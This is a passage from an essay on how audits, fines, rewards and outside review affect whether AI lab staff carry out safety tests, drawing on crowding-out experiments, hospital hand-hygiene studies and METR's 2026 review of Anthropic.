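The decision rule adds the threat of an audit to a researcher's existing motives and assumes that the threat leaves those motives unchanged. Economists usually make the same assumption, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, call separability. It often fails, because a reward or penalty can weaken people's other reasons for acting (crowding out) or strengthen them (crowding in). When crowding out is strong enough, a penalty increases the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

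### Distrust and prices

A penalty can offend people who would have behaved well without it. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach, German students acting as investors each sent money to another student, the trustee. The experimenters tripled the money, and the trustee decided how much to send back. Some investors could threaten to fine the trustee for returning less than they asked for. For the same investment, trustees returned less to investors who threatened the fine, and more to investors who could have threatened it but chose not to. Only a third of the investors who could threaten a fine chose not to, and they earned 50% more than those who threatened it.

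Everyone knew that the investor could choose whether to make the threat, so the trustees could infer something about the investor from that choice. An audit that covers every team in a lab gives people less reason to feel accused than one a manager imposes on a single team after an argument.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also describe a case at the Boston Fire Department, which in December 2001 replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days a year. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick that Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and over the next year sick days rose from 6,432 to 13,431. Anger probably explains much of this, but some firefighters may also have begun to see the 15 days as an allowance to use up.

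In the second explanation, the meaning of the rule changes. People who stay at work out of duty feel bad about taking a day off they don't need, whereas people with an allowance feel entitled to it. A fine can have the same effect if people come to see it as the price of breaking the rule.

### The day-care fine

The best-known evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, which closed at four in the afternoon. Parents sometimes came late, and a teacher had to stay behind with their children. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late arrivals for four weeks. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. They dropped it after 12 weeks. These are the average numbers of late arrivals per centre per week:

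| Centres | Weeks 1–4: no fine | Weeks 5–16: fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20: fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups doubled under the fine, from roughly one in 20 to one in ten, and stayed high after it ended. These rates are based on about 34 children per centre and five days a week. Most parents still came on time.

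The 10-shekel fine was small, about what a babysitter in Israel would have charged for the extra care. Babysitters earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late. A parent who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now feel that they had paid for the time, even though the money went to the centre's owner and not to the teacher.

Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. The original contract did not mention lateness, so parents could only guess what would happen if they were late too often; perhaps the centre would expel their child. Once the centre announced a small fine, they had reason to think it would do nothing worse. This would explain why lateness rose gradually over several weeks, as parents tested the limits, and why it did not fall when the fine ended. If this is right, a lab could weaken a safety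 rule by attaching a precise but trivial penalty to it, because staff may previously have feared something worse.

The same two economists repeated the study with ten centres and reported it in a short note, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). They let the economist Ariel Rubinstein phone the managers to ask about the study. Lateness again rose under the fine, and rose further after the centres removed it. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before the fine. That fits the idea that parents treated the fine as a low price for extra care better than the idea that it stopped the most punctual parents from feeling guilty about being late, although punctual parents may have had less use for the extra time.

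In online survey experiments that described a similar day-care centre, however, people said they would be late less often if there was a fine, and would return to their old habits once it ended. But they were predicting their own behaviour, and few people may foresee that a fine will ease their guilt.

Evidence about real parents comes from Asnières-sur-Seine, a French town near Paris that began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, found that late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96, a drop of 40%. They credit the scheme's design, which included consulting parents and staff before introducing the fine and justifying it by the trouble that lateness caused the staff. The fine also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

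Because exclusion was possible, French parents could not conclude that a fine was the worst that could happen. However, the town had no comparison group and introduced all three features together, so nobody can tell which mattered. Lateness was also much rarer there to begin with, at about 0.6% of pickups.

### When a reward hides the motive

A reward can also make a good act less satisfying, because neither the person nor anyone watching can be sure why they did it. In 2006 Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, turned this idea into a model. Each person chooses how much to contribute to a good cause, *a*, so as to get the highest value of

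(v_a + v_y × y) × a − C(a) + μ_a × E(v_a | a, y) − μ_y × E(v_y | a, y)

The first part is the direct benefit. Here v_a is how much the person cares about the cause, v_y is how much they care about money, y is the reward for each unit of contribution, and C(a) is the effort or other sacrifice involved. The last two terms concern the person's image. E(v_a | a, y) is how public-spirited the person would seem to an observer who saw the contribution and the reward, and E(v_y | a, y) is how greedy they would seem. The weights μ_a and μ_y are larger when the act is more visible and when the person cares more about these judgements. In self-signalling, the observer is the same person later.

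Raising the reward makes contributing more profitable but also makes it look greedier and less public-spirited. If the damage to people's image outweighs the money, they contribute less. A fine for not contributing has the same effect in the model as a reward for contributing.

Suppose the careful and careless researchers from the earlier example volunteer for an extra weekend of testing at the same rates as they refused an unsafe assignment (60% and 5%). Observers would again put the chance that someone is careful at 92% if they volunteer and 30% if they don't. If the lab then pays a bonus that raises the careless researchers' rate to 40% and leaves the careful researchers' rate at 60%, those chances become 60% and 40%, and the gap shrinks from just over 60 percentage points to 20. For a researcher who would give up 10 hours to be certain of seeming careful, the improvement in image from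 volunteering is worth about 6 hours before the bonus and only 2 afterwards. A bonus worth less than about 4 hours therefore makes this researcher less willing to volunteer.

The model also predicts when an incentive will reinforce itself. If nearly everyone does a routine check, people do it mainly to avoid the shame of being the exception. An incentive that persuades a few more people to comply makes the remaining exceptions look worse. If an act is rare, like refusing an unsafe assignment, people gain honour by standing out, but they gain less as others join in. This suggests that labs should attach incentives to routine checks, at least in quiet months, and not to acts of conscience.

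Bénabou and Tirole cite Switzerland's introduction of postal voting as evidence that image matters. The reform made voting easier, but it also hid who had voted. Patricia Funk found that overall turnout did not rise, and that it fell in small communities, where neighbours would have noticed who went to the polling station. This supports the model's assumption about visibility, but it doesn't test the prediction about money because the reform offered no reward.

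### Fifty experiments

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 economic experiments with more than 26,000 participants from 36 countries. Incentives weakened people's moral or social motives (crowding out) more often than they strengthened them (crowding in). Crowding in appeared in about three experiments in ten. A possible cause of crowding out in roughly half of the 50 was that the incentive made people treat a moral decision as a business one, and in others it was that people disliked being controlled. This dislike may start early in life. In a psychology experiment that the review also mentions, children under two eagerly fetched things for an adult, but helped 40% less after receiving a toy for it.

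These shares don't show how often incentives backfire at work. The reviewers chose games in which people could help or hurt one another, so participants usually had some generosity that incentives could reduce.

Crowding out is also easy to miss. Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala had 192 German students contribute to a common fund, in some cases with a bonus for whoever contributed most. The review compares what the students gave with what purely selfish players would have given, and with what the students would have given if the bonus had left their generosity intact:

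| Bonus | Selfish players | Actual students | If generosity had stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 37 | 37 |
| Low | 30 | 38 | 42 |
| High | 50 | 53 | 62 |

With the high bonus, contributions rose from 37 to 53, but the amount students gave beyond self-interest fell from 12 to 3. A lab that paid for extra tests might similarly get more of them but lose most of the goodwill that had produced the earlier ones, and it would notice the loss only when it stopped paying.

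The low bonus did almost nothing, which fits the review's distinction between the presence of an incentive and its size. Some of the harm comes from offering any incentive, while the benefit grows with the amount, so small incentives are the most likely to backfire. In another experiment, a small payment made people less willing to help a stranger load a sofa into a van, compared with no payment, but a moderate payment made them more willing.

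Incentives can also strengthen people's motives. Juan Camilo Cárdenas ran a game about sharing a natural resource in Colombian villages that depend on forests and fisheries. Without any penalty, villagers took 44% less than selfish players would have. With a small fine for taking too much, they took 55% less than selfish players facing the same fine would have. A larger fine had almost no further effect. Cárdenas thought the fine worked by reminding villagers that the resource belonged to everyone. Fines can also strengthen motives when players spend their own money to fine those who don't contribute, perhaps because the players imposing the fines have nothing to gain personally.

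Several of the experiments found that crowding out was greatest among people who cared most at the start. This is bad news for a lab whose staff joined because they were worried about AI. But lab staff are already paid to do safety tests, often partly in shares, so another payment may change the meaning of the work less than it would for a volunteer.

Research on performance at work and school is more favourable to incentives. In 2014 Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford pooled 40 years of studies and found that intrinsic motivation and incentives both predicted performance. Intrinsic motivation better predicted the quality of work, while incentives better predicted the quantity. A lab could therefore use incentives to make sure that researchers run tests, but should expect incentives to help less with making those tests thorough.

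### The 24-hour test with crowding out

In the worked example, an audit gave the researcher a one-in-five chance of losing 40 hours, an expected penalty of 8 hours. This raised the researcher's total from 19 hours to 27, enough for the 24-hour test.

Now suppose the audit destroys the researcher's respect for the rule, which was worth 6 hours. The other three motives are worth 13 hours and the expected penalty adds 8, for a total of 21, so the researcher skips the test again. For the total to reach 24, the expected penalty must be 24 − 13 = 11 hours. With a one-in-five chance of detection, that requires a penalty of 11 × 5 = 55 hours. If the lab keeps the penalty at 40 hours, it must catch 11/40 = 27.5% of skipped tests.

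The result depends heavily on how much damage the audit does:

| Effect of the audit on existing motives | Hours left without the penalty | Expected penalty needed | Penalty needed at a one-in-five chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 5 | 25 |
| Halves respect for the rule | 16 | 8 | 40 |
| Destroys respect for the rule | 13 | 11 | 55 |
| Destroys respect for the rule and expressive value | 10 | 14 | 70 |
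| Doubles respect for the rule | 25 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the audit convinces the researcher that the lab takes the test seriously, so the penalty becomes unnecessary. The small fine in Colombia may have convinced people in the same way.

A weak penalty can be worse than none. If the penalty is worth only 10 hours, the threat adds 2 hours and the loss of respect removes 6, so the total falls from 19 to 15. The researcher would skip the 24-hour test with or without the audit, but would have done a 16-hour test before the audit was introduced and now skips that too. Abolishing the audit may not help, because if respect for the rule doesn't return, as punctuality didn't in Haifa, the total drops to 13.

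The assumption that all respect for the rule disappears is pessimistic. In the traffic light task, a 10% chance of a check barely changed obedience and a 90% chance clearly raised it, so neither reduced respect for the rule enough to cancel the benefit of checking. However, the participants were anonymous strangers, with no employer whose distrust could offend them.

### Baum on how AI researchers react

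Seth Baum (2017) applied similar ideas to AI before the current frontier labs had safety frameworks. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* divides measures for promoting safer AI into extrinsic ones, which governments or institutions impose on researchers, and intrinsic ones, which make researchers want to build safer systems. Most earlier proposals were extrinsic and assumed that researchers would not choose safe designs voluntarily.

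Baum argues that the success of an extrinsic measure can depend on how researchers react to it. Laws that require owners to clean up after their dogs mostly work, though the authorities rarely enforce them, because people agree with them. Some people believe that a constitutional ban on flag burning in the United States would lead people to burn more flags in protest. Researchers who see a rule as ignorant or hostile could similarly look for ways around it.

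Baum proposes intrinsic measures such as building social norms in favour of beneficial AI and choosing messengers whom researchers respect. Advocates could also present safe design in ways that appeal to researchers, and stigmatise work that ignores it. But stigma is also a penalty, so it could cause the same resentment as a fine. Some messages will probably do very little, since the code of ethics made no measurable difference to software developers' choices.

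Baum had little research on AI to draw on and relied on examples from fields such as environmental protection. *Autonomy over authority* (Weinstein and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from a field closer to AI. Weinstein and colleagues asked health professionals about an imaginary law that would oblige them to share patient data to make medical AI fairer. In the first of three studies, with 133 participants, the more people said they would follow the law because it was fair or fitted their values, the more they intended to comply (a correlation of 0.63). Fear of punishment and concern for reputation were not significantly related to intention to comply. Across the three studies, these external pressures had either a positive effect or none.

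This is consistent with Baum's argument but doesn't establish it. People who think a law is fair are likely to say they would follow it, and nobody in the study faced a real penalty. The study also found no negative effect, which is mildly reassuring for those who favour penalties.

How researchers feel about a rule probably matters less when compliance is easy to check. A regulator can see whether a lab published a test report, so a researcher who resents the rule will still have to write one. It is much harder to see whether the tester searched thoroughly for faults, so resentment can do more damage to the testing itself.

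### Rewards and penalties in a race

Incentives may still be necessary, because goodwill doesn't remove the advantage a careless developer has over a careful one. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models this as a race between two developers for a large prize. In each round, a safe developer spends resources on precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer skips the precautions and moves at a higher speed, s, but has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out all its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

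If everyone is unsafe, they progress s times as fast but keep their gains only with probability 1 − p. Safety is therefore better for the developers as a group when s × (1 − p) is less than 1, or p is greater than 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer also takes the whole prize from a safe one, so safety wins out by itself only when p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, this gives three ranges:

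| Chance of disaster if unsafe | Better for developers as a group | What spreads without incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Incentives are needed in the middle range. In the model, a safe developer can slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to work with it, or speed up another safe developer by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer who takes it.

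In most of the middle range, punishment reduces unsafe behaviour at least as well as rewards do. Rewards do better when they slow the giver a lot but speed up the recipient much more. In one example, a developer gives up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 units to a safe partner's speed, and the chance of disaster is 75%. Developers who give such rewards can then displace unsafe ones. Safe developers who accept rewards without giving any do even better, so they displace the rewarders. The rewarders stay rare, but they help an unsafe population become safe.

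Below 33%, strong punishment can suppress fast development that would have benefited the developers as a group, but rewards do not. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the more prudent choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that strong penalties suit technologies known to be dangerous, such as new aircraft and medical products.

That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the developer who took the risk. If an AI system could also injure millions of other people, fast and unsafe development would be worth stopping at a much lower risk than 33%. The warning about excessive punishment is therefore weakest for the disasters that AI safety researchers worry about most. But penalties are also limited in these cases, because no fine could make up for a large enough disaster.

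The model also assumes that developers care only about their results, so they have no goodwill for incentives to weaken. This simplification is reasonable for companies but not for employees. Even so, a lab could borrow the idea of using speed as a reward. A team that tests thoroughly falls behind other teams, and the lab could give it extra computing power or staff to help it catch up. Unlike a cash bonus, this would make up for the lost time without suggesting that the team had tested for the money.

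### What a lab could pay for or punish

In *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior*, Nguyen, Lins and colleagues (2024) argue that companies rely too much on sanctions, and that rewards would better encourage AI developers to explain and document their decisions before anyone demands it. They theorize that rewards make developers feel competent and free to choose, which increases intrinsic motivation, and that sanctions do the opposite. They suggest bounties for finding faults such as bias, like those companies pay for security bugs.

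The theory is untested, though Nguyen and colleagues planned an experiment in which AI developers would respond to scenarios with different rewards and sanctions. The theory may also overstate the benefits of money. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 1999 meta-analysis by Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan, which found that praise tended to increase people's interest in a task, but that tangible rewards expected in advance tended to reduce it. They do specify that the rewards should not put pressure on developers, and a surprise award for good work meets that condition better than set payments for finding faults.

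There seems to be no public record of a frontier lab that promotes employees or pays them bonuses specifically for careful safety tests. The nearest example is Microsoft, which in 2024 tied part of its senior executives' pay to security goals and made security part of every employee's performance review. Bounties are better documented, but they mostly go to outsiders. Twitter, now X, ran a competition in 2021 to find bias in one of its algorithms, and in 2024 Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a general method of getting past its models' safeguards. The best-documented penalty at a frontier lab discouraged openness. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, former employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company.

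Promotion may be the most useful of these rewards, since researchers already compete for it and a lab would not have to decide how much to pay for each test. A promotion committee can also judge the quality of several years' work. But if it counts only what it can easily see, researchers will still get little credit for repeated pre-release tests.

A bounty for finding faults is easy to game. If a lab pays testers 4 hours' salary for each fault, a tester could spend 24 hours finding one serious fault and earn 4 hours' pay, or spend the same time finding 12 trivial ones and earn 48. The bounty for a serious fault would have to be 12 times as large to make the two equally attractive, and the lab would need someone to judge which faults are serious. Engineers could also leave a fault in place for a friend to find, so a lab shouldn't pay a bounty to anyone who worked on that part of the system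 or who could share the money with someone who did.

Penalties cause different problems. If a lab punishes late tests, testers will rush them. Anthropic saw this danger when it lengthened its testing interval after finishing a round three days late. If a lab punishes testers for faults that appear after a launch, they may describe every result as uncertain so that nobody can blame them later. If it penalizes known faults, managers could ask for fewer tests.

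A lab could avoid some of this by punishing only concealment, such as deleting a bad result or leaving it out of a report. A tester who later realises that a test was faulty could then admit it without being punished. But the lab can enforce this rule only if someone other than the tester can see the original results.

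## Checks by people other than the researcher

A lab depends less on its staff's motives when it has oversight, meaning that people who don't gain from skipping the safety step check the researcher's work. How much the researcher with the 24-hour test respects rules matters much less if a colleague with no stake in the launch has to see the full results before the model goes out. Auditors call this separation of duties, which means that the person who does the work, or profits from it, doesn't approve it.

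### From test to release

Anthropic, a leading lab, has separated these duties to some extent. Under the October 2024 version of its policy, staff tested a new model and compiled a Capability Report. In it they gave the results, argued that the model was still far enough below a dangerous level of ability, and recommended what to do about release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, then decided whether the argument was good enough, so either could object to a release. The company also asked internal and external experts for comments, but mainly to improve its methods for next time.

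The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. It is organised around Risk Reports and sets rules for their contents, publication, redaction and external review. The second Risk Report came out in August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it is 186 pages long and covers February to July, so the public record is organised by six-month period rather than by release.

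Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside Anthropic's management that helps choose its board, has also been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. It must also approve the company's choice of reviewer, according to the policy's change log. These powers do not allow the Trust to stop a launch.

Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, are still insiders, since both co-founded the company. They have a great deal to lose from an accident, but they also gain when a model ships on time, so neither fits the strict definition of oversight.

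A more basic weakness is that later reviewers depend on what the first tester did. Suppose one test in five is too weak to find a serious fault. If a second person reruns the tests independently and catches half of the weak ones, the share that goes unnoticed falls to one in ten. A third person with the same success rate brings it down to one in twenty. But if the second and third people only read the first tester's report, they can't tell a weak test from a strong one that found nothing, and the share stays near one in five however senior they are.

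Most other companies have written down less than Anthropic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic scored 75% on having a dedicated executive risk officer, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks also left it unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it.

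These scores measure documents, so a company's practice may be better or worse than its score suggests. The criteria are also demanding for a young industry. But a company doesn't need new science to name the person who can say no, and Stelling and colleagues found that a company copying the best governance practice already in use among its peers would score 75% on governance, where the median score is 20%.

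California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own safety framework, although it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to keep the commitments in their frameworks, but also a reason to word those commitments vaguely.

### What an outside reviewer examines

A third-party compliance review checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, whereas an adequacy review assesses whether the framework is any good. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts the evidence a compliance reviewer could use into four kinds. The last column of the table below applies them to a single safety test.

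| Kind of evidence | Examples | What it could reveal about a test |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Published policies, organisation charts | Who was supposed to run and approve it |
| Procedural | Internal reports, system documentation | How the company told staff to run it |
| Operational | Staff interviews, external inquiries | Whether staff ran it that way |
| Technical | Monitoring systems, code | Whether the records match the report |

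With each row of the table, the reviewer needs more access and the company takes more risk. Homewood and colleagues describe a case in which somebody at Amazon Web Services noticed a security weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. Labs risk leaks of their model weights and of knowledge about how they train models. They can reduce this risk by logging every file a reviewer opens and keeping some documents in a supervised room. A review may also uncover security holes that the lab didn't know about.

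Finding a suitable reviewer is difficult. The big accounting firms have long experience of compliance reviews but know little about frontier models. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know the models but had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote their paper. They suggest using one reviewer of each kind. METR is one of the authors' employers.

A review's value depends on choices that outsiders may never hear about. In the most minimal version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm examines only structural evidence, and the company announces that a review took place but does not delay any launch to wait for the result. In the most thorough version, accountants and AI experts examine all four kinds of evidence every year and publish a summary, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. After either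 review, the company could truthfully say that an independent party had reviewed its compliance.

The complaint about box-ticking is strongest when a commitment is too vague to break. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, said that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The company complies whether or not it consults anyone, so a reviewer can only tick the clause off. Homewood and colleagues propose replacing such clauses with conditions, so that a particular test result obliges the company to consult an expert. They also propose that reviewers list every commitment that was too vague to check. This second remedy seems more useful, because reviewers can report the vagueness without waiting for the company to rewrite its policy. It works much less well if the company keeps the list private.

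### Why staff hold back

Interviews are probably the best way to learn about a badly run test. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told reviewers about problems they had not shared with senior managers. They also list reasons employees stay quiet: fear of retaliation, doubt that anything will change, confidentiality agreements, and a wish to protect their pay. Raising a concern can also create a legal risk, since evidence that a company knew of a danger and did nothing could count against it in court.

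Staff may also protect one another. In an experiment the paper cites, people were more willing to act dishonestly as a group when they shared a reward. Staff share the rewards of a launch, and they share the gains from a rising share price when nearly all of them own shares.

Companies can offer private interviews or anonymous surveys, and can tell staff exactly what their confidentiality agreements allow them to say. But anonymity is hard to provide in a small team. If four people tested a model and one tells a reviewer that the last two days of testing never happened, their manager can probably guess who it was. Reviewers can make the source harder to identify by choosing the interviewees themselves, speaking to everyone on the team, and asking for original records that would reveal the same problem. Homewood and colleagues also suggest bonuses for compliance, but these could weaken the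 goodwill that makes people candid.

Such checks will no longer be entirely voluntary from 2028, when an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will start requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Because labs release several models a year, a yearly audit will mostly cover models already in use. It can still deter a lab from cutting corners, since the lab knows somebody will go through its records later, but it can't replace a person who is able to stop a release before it happens.

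### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough published test of outside access so far ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The findings are relevant to compliance because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for research accelerated by AI, but this was not a compliance review.

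Anthropic showed METR a great deal. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list, which includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, internal staff surveys, records of code written and about 15 interviews. Two of Anthropic's leading experts on the question also met the team often and collected data for it. But the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that Anthropic dropped one planned check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. The check would have covered how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making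 them safer.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

A second finding matters more here because it concerns what Anthropic had already told the public. The August Risk Report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown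 Calls* reports that METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

The public sentence was technically true, since 1.97 is less than 2, and a reviewer who had only the published report would have found no error in it. It took someone with both versions to notice that the public answer was firmer and more reassuring than the company's internal one.

The stakes of this understatement were modest. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had been harsher about the previous report, which Anthropic had supported partly with a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) objected in May that the survey's sample was too small and its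 questions too coarse to support the conclusion.

Most of METR's own evidence is hidden too. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that material, but not what the material was.

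McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other labs a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks that METR is worried about. His argument is reasonable, but it would be more convincing from someone who did not also benefit from the secrecy. A public body with no product to sell could read the full version without publishing it. thezvi backs a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena the full version from Anthropic.

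### Reviewers who need to be invited back

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from Anthropic, though it gets free use of Anthropic's models. But it can't do this work without an invitation, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had also discussed a role at Anthropic and received an offer. They declined it, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed their work.

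It is hard to tell whether such ties softened the result, because nobody outside can see what else METR might have written. METR published its findings while Anthropic was preparing to go public, but this is weak evidence of independence, since "twice as fast" is not obviously bad news for an investor. Better evidence is that METR said the company's public report understated the acceleration and complained openly about how much it could not share, both of which a timid reviewer would have left out.

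Ordinary auditing has a more direct version of the same problem, because the client pays the auditor. Homewood and colleagues note that auditors want to keep large clients and may go easy on them, especially if they also sell them other services. But auditors also have a reason to protect their reputation by being strict, since a company gains little from the approval of a reviewer nobody trusts.

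Access has since widened. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get access much like an employee's, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have company computers and office space. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute.

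Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, is on the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The same article cites a Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish. Both companies still choose who reviews them, though Anthropic's Trust has to approve some of Anthropic's choices, which helps a little. McCandlish called the November assessment separate from the new arrangement, so it doesn't show how the better terms work in practice.

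Even an evaluator with good access relies on the developer to tell the truth. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts and other material from Anthropic, but METR said at the time that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

### Hand-washing with and without an audience

No lab has published a comparison of how its testers behave with and without somebody checking. Hospitals have made such comparisons for hand-washing, which resembles a routine safety step in that it takes effort, it mostly protects other people, and a single lapse usually has no visible consequence.

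In *Do physicians clean their hands?* (2016), Adam Kovacs-Litman and colleagues placed observers in a Canadian hospital without telling staff what they were recording. The hospital's regular auditors, whom staff could recognise, were counting over the same period:

| Group | Compliance seen by known auditors | Compliance seen by hidden observers |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 83.7% | 50.0% |
| Nurses | 85.8% | 45.1% |
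| Doctors | 73.2% | 54.2% |

The auditors' compliance figures were too high and misleadingly put nurses ahead of doctors, since nurses did better only when they knew that somebody was counting. The two sets of observers didn't watch the same moments, so differences in where and when they looked could explain part of the gap.

An electronic system avoids that problem. In *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues (2014) used sensors that recorded every use of soap and hand rub on two hospital units for eight months and tracked where the auditors were. Dispensers within sight of an auditor averaged 3.75 uses an hour, compared with 1.48 for those out of sight at the same time. The rate rose after the auditor arrived, so it is unlikely that the difference arose because auditors had picked busy corridors.

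If lab staff react the same way, a reviewer who visits for a week will see the lab at its best. Visits would still be useful, because tests run during that week really would be better. But a compliance rate from announced visits is weak evidence of compliance during the other 51 weeks.

Constant checking avoids this, but it can do harm if it later stops. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (2017), Bradley Staats and colleagues studied 71 hospital units where electronic badges recorded each person's hand-washing. Compliance rose substantially on average. The benefit grew at first and then slowly declined over the three and a half years of data. When several units later stopped monitoring, their compliance fell below its level before monitoring began. Perhaps staff had come to treat hand-washing as something they did for the monitoring system. So a lab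 should be wary of introducing close monitoring that it doesn't intend to keep.

Sensors can detect less of what matters in AI work than in hand-washing. A dispenser registers each dose, and cleaning hands takes little more than using one. A lab's computers can record that a test ran, on which model and for how long, but not the questions the tester didn't think to ask. Hand-washing also takes seconds and happens many times in a shift, so a few weeks of counting gives a reliable rate, while a lab may run its most important tests only a few times a year.

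Some lapses in AI work leave no sign even when nobody is hiding anything. ai.rud.is points out that Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous use, which the company had not noticed earlier. Anthropic had to revise its assessment of chemical and biological risk for a period that had already passed. Many people at the company would have wanted to know about the gap, but presumably none had reason to look for it.

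### Safety officers who know the laboratory

In *Governing the Gap* (2011), Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey used observation and interviews rather than counts of violations. They studied the environmental, health and safety staff of a research university as it built a new system for managing hazards in its laboratories. The scientists there were used to running their own labs, much as AI researchers are, and the safety staff had little power to give them orders.

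Huising and Silbey assume that everyday work never matches a set of rules perfectly. The safety officers who kept work close enough to the rules did so through their relationships with people in the labs. They talked openly about the gap between rule and practice and asked questions that weren't limited to a checklist. They also pieced together different people's accounts of a problem and worked out solutions that the scientists could accept. Huising and Silbey call this relational regulation.

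The study covers a single university and describes how such work gets done in more detail than how much safer it made the laboratories. Still, it offers a better answer to box-ticking than a longer checklist. A safety officer who visits every week may learn that a test has become pointless, or that everyone skips the last part of it, well before an annual auditor would. But she may also grow fond of the team and start to overlook things. A lab could therefore have safety staff work alongside the researchers and an outsider check a sample of what those staff approve.

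A chemical safety officer can see an unlabelled bottle or a blocked fire exit as she walks past, but her counterpart in an AI lab can't tell by looking around that a tester made only one attempt when ten were needed.

### Delay, and what no check can supply

Checks take time, and people at a lab racing its competitors will resent the delay. Homewood and colleagues accept that reviews take up the attention of managers, lawyers and researchers, and that smaller companies may find them too expensive. But a lab doesn't have to check everything before every launch.

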